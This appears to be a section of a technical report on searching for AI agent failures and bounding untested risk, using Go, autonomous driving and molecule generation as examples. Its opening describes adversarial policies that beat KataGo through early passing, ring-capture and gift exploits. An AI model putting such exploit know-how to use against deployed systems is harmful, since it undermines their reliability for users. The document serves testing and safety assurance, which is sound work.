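The strongest example of a valid failure in unfamiliar situations comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat KataGo using only legal moves.

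The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and when it planned ahead, it used the network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions, then against stronger ones that searched more positions before each move.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, it lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program and found a completely different weakness.

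In this second attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group and fails to detect that the ring is in danger of capture. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

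The attacking program is otherwise bad at Go. Amateurs beat it easily, which shows that the failures were avoidable.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. People had used KataGo widely since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

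### How the defended versions fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attack but not retrained ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first defence alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer.

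| Version attacked | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on rings and gifts | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
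| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the rules then stop it from taking a stone back. All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring.

The defences did help. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the second row falls to 27% at 65,536 positions per move. The separately trained attack on the nine-round version won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions. But that attack took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, and a human expert could reproduce some of the attacks on the defended versions.

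The rings look so alike to people that defending against one is about as easy as against another. Tseng and colleagues infer that what KataGo learns about one ring doesn't carry over smoothly to the others. A tester who confirms that a known failure no longer occurs therefore can't assume that similar failures are gone too.

### What a search near self-play would have missed

A failure search using a generator trained on KataGo's self-play games would probably have missed the ring attack. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have run such a search.

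Endangered rings must have been rare in self-play, because adding them to fewer than one game in a thousand made a difference. If they had been common, KataGo would already have had many chances to learn about them. Tseng and colleagues suggest they were rare because playing only against an equal opponent with the same way of thinking may discourage exploration. A generator trained on the self-play games would have given such positions little probability. A density penalty would have steered the search away from them, and a validator trained on the same games might have rejected any that appeared.

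The search was likely, but not certain, to miss them. The generator might have learned to combine familiar shapes into a ring. A method that targets rare latent regions, as CIT4DNN does, would have had a better chance of finding the ring.

### Replacing the prior with rules

When explicit rules define validity, a search can use them in place of a learned prior. Wang and colleagues needed no model of what Go games usually look like, because the rules excluded every illegal move. Fontaine and colleagues' kitchen constraints could serve the same purpose for a household robot. Hagg and colleagues also found that searching parameters directly produced more varied shapes than searching a latent space, which is another reason to try this.

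Rules that check single positions can miss an unrealistic history. Wang and colleagues describe another attack that makes KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. They object that the resulting move history implies KataGo chose a seemingly poor move on its previous turn. Their own attack avoids this problem by playing every game from the start, so KataGo's real decisions lead to every position. Similarly, a driving test can start from ordinary traffic and control only the other vehicles, within limits on acceleration and steering, instead of placing the cars directly in a dangerous arrangement.

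This approach can require a lot of computation. The ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what KataGo's training had used. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation. It uses quality-diversity search to find settings where an agent does badly, without training an attacker.

Go is also an unusually favourable case for using rules as the constraint, because an opponent wants to win and KataGo could therefore face any legal strategy that works. Most drivers aren't trying to cause a crash. A trained attacker could obey every physical limit and still drive in a way that no one would, so rules alone don't ensure that a traffic scenario is realistic.

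### Splitting the test budget

A team can run some of its simulations inside the generator's range and others outside it, where only the rules apply. No study in this section compares different splits for testing agents. The closest evidence comes from training, where Stutz and colleagues combined regular and on-manifold failures. This let them trade accuracy on ordinary images against robustness to the regular attack.

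The two searches shouldn't share all their starting points, because an unconstrained search that begins from failures that the generator produced may find only similar ones. Tseng and colleagues sometimes started from an early attacker that had not yet learned the ring strategy, to find more varied attacks. One of these runs discovered the gift attack, but another found the ring strategy again.

A team could begin with a fixed split of the search budget, such as 70% inside the generator's range and 30% outside, and review the first results before allocating the rest. The number of new kinds of valid failure is a better guide than the total number of failures. Keeping some of the budget outside the range makes sense even when that search finds nothing at first. The ring attack appeared only after the researchers had patched the passing fault and searched again.

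### Widening the generator

A third approach keeps the generator but trains it to produce valid scenarios that it used to leave out. Lee, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery*, developed such a method, ActFlow, for designing molecules. They define a model's generable set as

Ω = {x : p(x) ≥ τ}

where p(x) is the probability density the model gives to a design x and τ is a small threshold. This makes the idea of a generator's range precise, since τ says how little probability counts as negligible. The aim is to enlarge the set until it covers all valid designs, using a verifier, an external check that labels each design valid or invalid.

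The obvious method is to generate samples, keep the valid ones and retrain on them. Lee and colleagues use a simple Gaussian model to show how this can fail. The model's samples spread widely in some directions and very little in m others. To expand, it needs samples that lie unusually far out in the m narrow directions and also point towards a new valid region, which forms a cone with an angle φ between its axis and its edge. The probability that one sample does both is at most

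η · exp(−(m − 1)·cos²φ / 2)

where η is an upper limit on the chance of getting far enough out in any direction. If η is 1%, φ is 45° and m is 41, this is about 4.5 in 10 million. With m = 81, even a million samples would have at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including a single useful one. The verifier can't help, because it never receives the designs that matter. Lee and colleagues present this as an illustration and not as proof that the obvious method always fails.

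ActFlow looks for useful samples deliberately. In each round it does the following:

1. Estimate how uncertain the verifier's answer is for different designs, given the answers so far. The estimate, σ(x), uses the generator's own internal features, so designs that the network represents similarly count as similar.
2. Sample new designs from the distribution q that maximises the average of σ(x) minus β·KL(q ‖ p), where p is the current model.
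3. Ask the verifier about the new designs.
4. Retrain the model on the valid ones, and in some experiments also push it away from the invalid ones.

A large β gives ordinary sampling. With β near zero, the search goes wherever the verifier's output is least certain, even where the model can no longer be used to judge what is valid. As with the KL penalty on question-writing models, each round can reach only designs that already have some probability under p. Retraining then changes p, which widens the range for the next round.

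Lee and colleagues measured coverage by grouping similar valid designs into clusters and counting the clusters.

| Designs | Original model | Retrained on all its samples | Retrained on valid samples | ActFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules | 36 | 45 | 89 | 144 |
| Therapeutic peptides | 44 | 0 | 60 | 358 |
| Protein sequences | 67 | 64 | 50 | 103 |

For smaller molecules, ActFlow reached 88 clusters, compared with 45 for retraining on valid samples. For proteins, retraining on valid samples lowered coverage, which fits the argument that a model retrained on its own output can come to produce mostly the kinds of output it already generates well.

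More coverage sometimes meant more invalid designs. 42% of ActFlow's peptides were valid, compared with 71% after retraining on valid samples. A design counted as valid if it passed a computer check, such as whether a string of symbols describes a peptide. Lee and colleagues say future work must show whether the new designs lead to real discoveries.

### What agent scenarios would require

Lee and colleagues did not try ActFlow on test scenarios for agents. The main obstacle is the verifier, because software can check whether a kitchen is solvable but nothing comparable can check whether a traffic scene is realistic. A verifier trained on the generator's own data would have the same gaps as the generator.

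ActFlow's theoretical guarantee also assumes that validity changes gradually across the generator's internal features. Moving one counter can turn a solvable kitchen into an impossible one, so this assumption may not hold unless the features represent things like blocked paths.

The guarantee covers only valid designs that the method can reach from the original ones through a series of small valid steps. A camera-image generator trained on dry roads might reach snow through wet roads and then light sleet. A traffic model that represents only the positions and speeds of vehicles could not reach snow unless someone first added weather to the model.

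ActFlow also searches for new valid designs whether or not an agent would fail on them. To find failures, a tester would need to search for them after the expansion, or add the agent's performance to the quantity that guides the sampling.

### More to review, and no probabilities

Searching outside the generator's range usually produces more invalid cases for people to review. Suppose 1,000 simulations inside the range give 50 apparent failures, of which 40 are valid, while 1,000 outside it give 200, of which 20 are valid. Reviewers then have to look at 1.25 cases for each valid failure inside the range and 10 for each one outside it. Searching outside may still be worthwhile if those 20 valid failures include a fault that the generator could never have revealed.

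These searches also don't indicate how often the failures they find would happen. A rule-based search has no prior from which to estimate this. After ActFlow's retraining, a design's density partly reflects where the method searched, so it can't be used to estimate frequency either.

KataGo's 97% loss rate likewise applies only to games against that attacker. Its loss rate in ordinary use depends on how many opponents know the attack. The number of opponents who knew it was probably close to zero before the researchers published it, and rose afterwards without any change to the program.

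## Estimating the risk that remains untested

After a failure search, a team usually wants to know how likely the agent is to fail in a real scenario. The generator's range splits this probability p into two parts:

p = (1 − u)·f_in + u·f_out

Here u is the share of real scenarios outside the range, f_in is the agent's failure rate in real scenarios inside it, and f_out is the failure rate outside it. Simulations can estimate f_in once reviewers have removed the invalid failures, and attempts to reproduce held-out recordings can estimate u. But a search inside the range gives no information about f_out, which could be as high as 1. Without any assumption about the outside, the upper bound has to include all of u:

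p ≤ (1 − u)·f_in + u

### A worked bound

Suppose the generator can't reproduce 15 of 5,000 held-out recordings, or 0.3%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on u is then about 0.46%. Suppose also that the agent fails in 1 in 100,000 scenarios inside the range. If it always fails outside the range, the upper bound on p is about 0.463%, or 1 in 216. If it never fails there, p is about 1 in 100,000. The evidence is consistent with both values, although the first is more than 460 times the second.

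Improving the agent inside the range hardly changes the bound. Reducing its failure rate there to one in a million lowers the bound only from 0.463% to 0.462%.

Reproducing every recording helps more, but it doesn't prove that u is zero. The chance of seeing no omissions in n independent recordings is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on u of about 3/n.

| Held-out recordings | Not reproduced | 95% upper bound on u |
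|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.46% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.06% |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001% |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% |

Supporting a claim that the generator omits fewer than one real scenario in a million requires about three million recordings, all of which the generator can reproduce. If it can't reproduce one of them, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

Even a failure rate of one in a million scenarios may not be a low risk. If a scenario lasts 20 seconds, an hour of driving contains 180 of them, so that rate means about one failure every 5,600 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have almost two failures a day.

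The team can tighten the bound by running the agent directly on the 15 recordings the generator couldn't reproduce. If the agent handles all of them, none of the 5,000 recordings was both outside the range and a failure. The upper bound on u·f_out is then 3/5,000, or 0.06%, about an eighth of the earlier bound on u. The recorded vehicles can't react to the agent in such a replay, so some of these successes may be misleading.

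But if the agent handled all 5,000 recordings without failing, the recordings alone would give a bound of 0.06% on its whole failure rate. Generated scenarios can make the estimate of f_in very precise, but the bound for scenarios outside the generator's range still depends on how much real data the team has.

### Why recordings from the same log are too optimistic

Teams often split one log of recordings into training and held-out data, so both have the same gaps. If the fleet drove only in summer, the held-out data has no snow, and the measured omission rate doesn't reflect the generator's inability to produce it.

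If a share m of real scenarios could never have entered the log, and the generator can produce none of them, then

u = m + (1 − m)·u_log

where u_log is the share omitted among the kinds of scenario that the log could contain. With m = 2%, the bound of 0.46% becomes about 2.5%. The log itself can't provide m. Weather records can show how much driving happens in snow, but a team has no such figure for a hazard that nobody has listed.

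Filters cause the same problem. A recording system that saves only hard-braking events will miss the times the car passed close to a pedestrian without braking. If engineers delete recordings with sensor faults, they also delete some of the conditions in which the agent is most likely to fail.

The recordings are also not independent. Suppose the 5,000 come from 100 drives, with 50 recordings each, and recordings from the same drive have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 850 independent recordings. With no omissions, the bound on u_log is then about 0.35% instead of 0.06%.

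A better test holds out a whole city or season, or uses crash records from another organisation. If the generator omits 0.3% of scenes from familiar cities but 4% from a new one, the team has some idea of what to expect in the next city, although it is based on only one new city, however many scenes that city provides.

### When the generator gets the frequencies wrong

The failure rate f_in has to reflect how often each scenario occurs in the world, which may differ from how often the generator produces it. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports simulations in which the car under test collided with another vehicle in about 760 of every million runs when that vehicle came from the north, but in 1.5 of every million when it came from the south. If all four directions are equally common, the overall rate is about 220 per million. If only 5% of vehicles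 come from the north and the rest come equally from the other three directions, it falls to about 70 per million.

The total variation distance measures the largest possible error of this kind. For the real distribution P and the generator's distribution Q, it is

TV(P, Q) = the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets of scenarios A

The scenarios in which the agent fails are one such set, so

P(failure) ≤ Q(failure) + TV(P, Q)

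This bound covers scenarios that the generator produces too rarely as well as those it omits, so u doesn't need to be added separately.

Suppose cars cut in with a very short gap in 4% of real scenarios but 1% of generated ones, and everything else matches. The agent fails in a tenth of the short-gap scenarios and never otherwise. Its real failure rate is 0.4%, but random draws from the generator give 0.1%, even though the generator omits nothing. Adding the total variation distance of 3% to the generated rate gives an upper bound of 3.1%, which is correct but nearly eight times the real rate.

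A bound on the ratio between the two distributions would be more useful. If no scenario is more than R times as common in the world as in the generator's output, the real failure rate is at most R times the generated one. Here R is 4, which gives a bound of exactly 0.4%. R is hard to estimate because it depends on the scenario that the generator underproduces most.

Total variation is also very hard to bound from above. A classifier that can tell real scenarios from generated ones gives a lower bound. If it sees equal numbers of each and gets 60% right, total variation is at least 20%. But a classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that total variation is small, because a better classifier might still tell the scenarios apart.

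Better classifiers wouldn't fully solve this. If a generator only picked from a fixed list of a trillion trillion real scenarios, a million of its samples would look just like a million new real scenarios, with almost no repeats. But if real scenarios vary continuously, the list covers none of their probability, and the total variation distance is 1. Samples alone therefore can't prove that the distance is small. The team also needs assumptions, such as that probabilities change smoothly between similar scenarios.

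Even with such assumptions, supporting a claim of one in a million requires the distance to be below a millionth. The best possible classifier would then be right at most 50.00005% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% would take more than a trillion examples.

### Importance sampling can be confidently wrong

Random draws are an inefficient way to estimate a small failure rate. Importance sampling draws instead from a distribution q that produces failures more often, then corrects for this with weights:

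estimate = (1/n)·Σᵢ L(xᵢ)·1[agent fails on xᵢ], where L(x) = p(x)/q(x)

p is the original distribution, and 1[…] equals 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. If q makes failures 1,000 times as common, each failure counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives nonzero probability to every scenario in which the agent could fail.

The estimate can still be badly wrong in practice. Suppose a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, describes each scenario. The agent fails when x is above 3.72 (probability 1 in 10,000) or below −3.43 (probability 3 in 10,000). A search finds only the upper region, so the tester draws samples from a normal distribution centred on 3.72.

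After 10,000 draws, the tester will typically report a failure rate close to 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 2% of that rate and a 95% interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.04 in 10,000. The true rate is 4 in 10,000, but the tester will see no sign of a problem in the results.

The formula is still unbiased, but only because of draws that almost never occur. About one draw in two trillion falls below −3.43, and each of those has a weight of at least 350 million. If one occurred among the 10,000, the estimated probability would be more than 35,000.

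This example is covered by a theorem in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove that the estimate settles near the probability of the region that the tester found. Meanwhile, the error calculated from the samples stays small, so the usual reliability check is falsely reassuring.

They also demonstrated the problem in experiments. In a two-dimensional test with two main failure regions, a simple cross-entropy method found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, often with a reported relative error below 5%. Giving the method two normal distributions instead of one largely fixed this. In another test, failures lay in every direction around a five-dimensional ball, and even a mixture of 75 normal distributions gave estimates that were too low. The researchers could see this error because they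 could calculate the true answer, which a tester of a real agent can't do.

### A guaranteed upper bound, under one assumption

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, aims for an upper bound instead of an exact estimate. It assumes that if the agent fails in one scenario, it also fails in any scenario that is at least as extreme in every respect. Under this assumption, an agent that passes when the lead car brakes at 4 m/s² on a road of a given slipperiness must also pass when the car brakes more gently on a road with more grip.

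1. Run an ordinary search and label each scenario as a pass or a failure.
2. For every pass, mark all scenarios that are no more extreme in any respect as safe.
3. Train a neural network to separate passes from failures, then adjust its threshold until it calls nothing safe outside the marked region.
4. Find the most probable scenario in each part of the remaining region, and use importance sampling centred on all of them to estimate the region's total probability.

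The remaining region includes every failure and usually some safe scenarios, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound still holds if the neural network is poor, but it is looser.

In a random-walk test, the bound was at most 2.5 times the true probability. The researchers also tested a car following another car whose throttle changes at random 15 times in a minute. They calculated that their method could check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million by running 1,000 simulations in about 400 seconds, while random simulation would take 3.7 months.

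The assumption suits car-following, since harder braking by the lead car is generally more dangerous. It fails at a junction, where the other car may cause a crash if it arrives two seconds late but not if it arrives ten seconds late. It is also unlikely to hold in a generator's latent space, where larger values don't naturally correspond to greater danger. Arief and colleagues suggest that one could train a latent space in which it does hold, but they did not try this.

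Deep-PrAE also requires a known input distribution. If a generator supplies that distribution, the method can bound the failure rate under the generator's prior, but the team still has to add u.

### Adding ordinary samples

A simpler safeguard is a defensive mixture, which draws some scenarios from the original distribution:

q_mix = α·p + (1 − α)·q

No weight can then exceed 1/α. With α = 10%, the largest possible weight is 10 instead of hundreds of millions.

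In the earlier example, about 1,000 of the 10,000 draws would be ordinary ones, and there is only a 26% chance that at least one of them falls in the missed region. If one does, the estimate jumps from about 1 to 11 in 10,000 and the interval becomes much wider, so the tester knows to investigate. For a 95% chance of at least one such draw, the tester needs about 100,000 draws in total.

The ordinary draws put an upper limit on the probability of failures the tester may have missed. If none of the 1,000 draws reveals a failure outside the known region, unknown failure regions have a total probability of at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That limit is 30 times the reported failure rate, so leaving it out would seriously mislead readers. It covers only scenarios the generator can produce, because the ordinary draws come from the same generator.

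### Estimating how much remains unseen

Good–Turing estimation addresses a related question, which is how likely the next sample is to be of a type not seen before. The estimate is

unseen probability ≈ f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in n samples. If the samples are independent draws from one distribution, any of them could equally well have come last. A sample whose type appears only once would have been new if it had come last, so the share of such samples estimates the chance that the next one is new. If 20 of 5,000 scenarios are the only examples of their type, the unseen types have a total probability of about 0.4%.

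Marcel Böhme applied this to fuzzing, which means feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. In *STADS* (2018), the types are paths through the software's code. If none of the paths seen so far has crashed, the chance of finding a new path is an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability. In one example, the estimate was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day.

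In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme proposes that security assessors report this figure as residual risk and that certification companies set a maximum for it. He defines residual risk as the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, assuming the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. The estimate does not cover attackers who work differently. For example, the Go program that beat KataGo exploited a weakness that KataGo's millions of ordinary games had not exposed.

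Adaptive search breaks the estimate's assumption that all samples come from one distribution, because its later samples depend on its earlier results. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018), for example, describes a fuzzer that learns which input changes work best and uses them more often. The distribution therefore shifts during the search, and the order of the samples matters.

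The estimate can be too low or too high. A search that keeps returning to known failures might produce 10,000 scenarios of five types, with about 2,000 of each. No type appears exactly once, so the estimated unseen probability is zero, even if the generator can produce hundreds of other types. A quality-diversity search deliberately looks for new types, so it may find many that appear only once, which would make the estimate too high. *Assurances in Software Testing* itself calls for new methods for cases where the assumptions don't hold.

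A team can avoid the problem by setting aside part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for independent draws from the generator and calculating the statistics only from those. The estimate then describes unseen types within the generator's output. The team could also apply the same formula to real recordings, using one scene from each drive to keep the scenes independent, to estimate how much of the traffic on the same routes is of types missing from the log.

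The estimate also depends on how finely the team defines scenario types. It is 100% if every scene counts as unique, and probably zero if the only types are "urban" and "motorway". An agent can also fail in a new scenario of a familiar type, so the probability of unseen types is not an upper bound on the failure rate unless all scenarios within a type have the same outcome.

### What standards and regulations require

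ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system mistaking a reflection for a lane marking. This is called the safety of the intended functionality, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists it as a process measure in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It requires developers to look for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from those that remain is acceptably low.

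Failure search helps with the first task because each valid failure turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one. The second task requires an estimate of the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain, and the number of failures found doesn't provide one. The standard leaves developers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria.

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved global rules for automated driving systems that are more specific about evidence from simulation. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet credibility criteria and that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring its performance after deployment.

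One of the new texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties do so, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes R185's paragraphs on coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits from a strict reading of them. The quoted text requires manufacturers to explain how they select scenarios and to give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Assessors check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together provide enough coverage to support the manufacturer's safety claims.

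None of the quoted paragraphs limits the share of real scenarios that a generator may omit. A manufacturer could therefore report high coverage of a generator's latent space no matter how many real scenarios the generator omits. An assessor would have to ask how the manufacturer knows that the latent space represents the whole operational design domain.

Other documents give assessors grounds to ask what a generator omits. A June 2026 amendment to the companion global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A generator's omission rate is such a limitation. Draft guidance from the European Commission, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), proposes judging coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and compliance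 with traffic rules, and says that none of these is enough alone.

ISO also has guidelines for assessing virtual test environments for automated driving, but they don't cover the validation of individual simulation models, such as models of sensors or vehicle dynamics. A team that uses a generator within a qualified test environment would still need separate evidence about the generator.

### What a test report should state

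A reader needs the following information to judge a claim about an agent's failure rate.

1. The version of the agent, the conditions that the claim covers, and whether the rate is per scenario, per hour or per kilometre.

2. Where and when the generator's training data were recorded, and what the recording system or the engineers filtered out.

3. How many held-out recordings the team tried to reproduce, how many separate drives and places they came from, the tolerance, the number of omissions and the upper bound on u.

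4. What the agent did in the recordings that the generator couldn't reproduce.

5. The number of independent random draws and the number of valid failures among them, separately from the results of any adaptive search.

6. How the team corrected for differences between real and generated frequencies, or a statement that it made no correction.

7. For importance sampling, the failure regions that the sampler targeted, the share of ordinary draws, the largest weight, and the upper bound on unknown failure regions.

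8. How often failures in the simulator also happen in reality, and how often real failures happen in the simulator.

9. What the team searched outside the generator's range, with how many simulations, and what it found.

10. The failure rate inside the range and the overall bound with u added. If the team reports a lower overall figure, it should name each assumption that lowers it and give the evidence.

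For the example at the start, suppose that the inside rate comes from 300,000 random draws without a failure, that the team has corrected for real frequencies, and that the recordings are independent and representative. The team could then report: "We are 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 scenarios of the kinds our generator can produce. The generator could not reproduce 15 of 5,000 real recordings. If the agent failed in every scenario of the kinds the generator omits, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 216." The last figure combines two limits, each with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.
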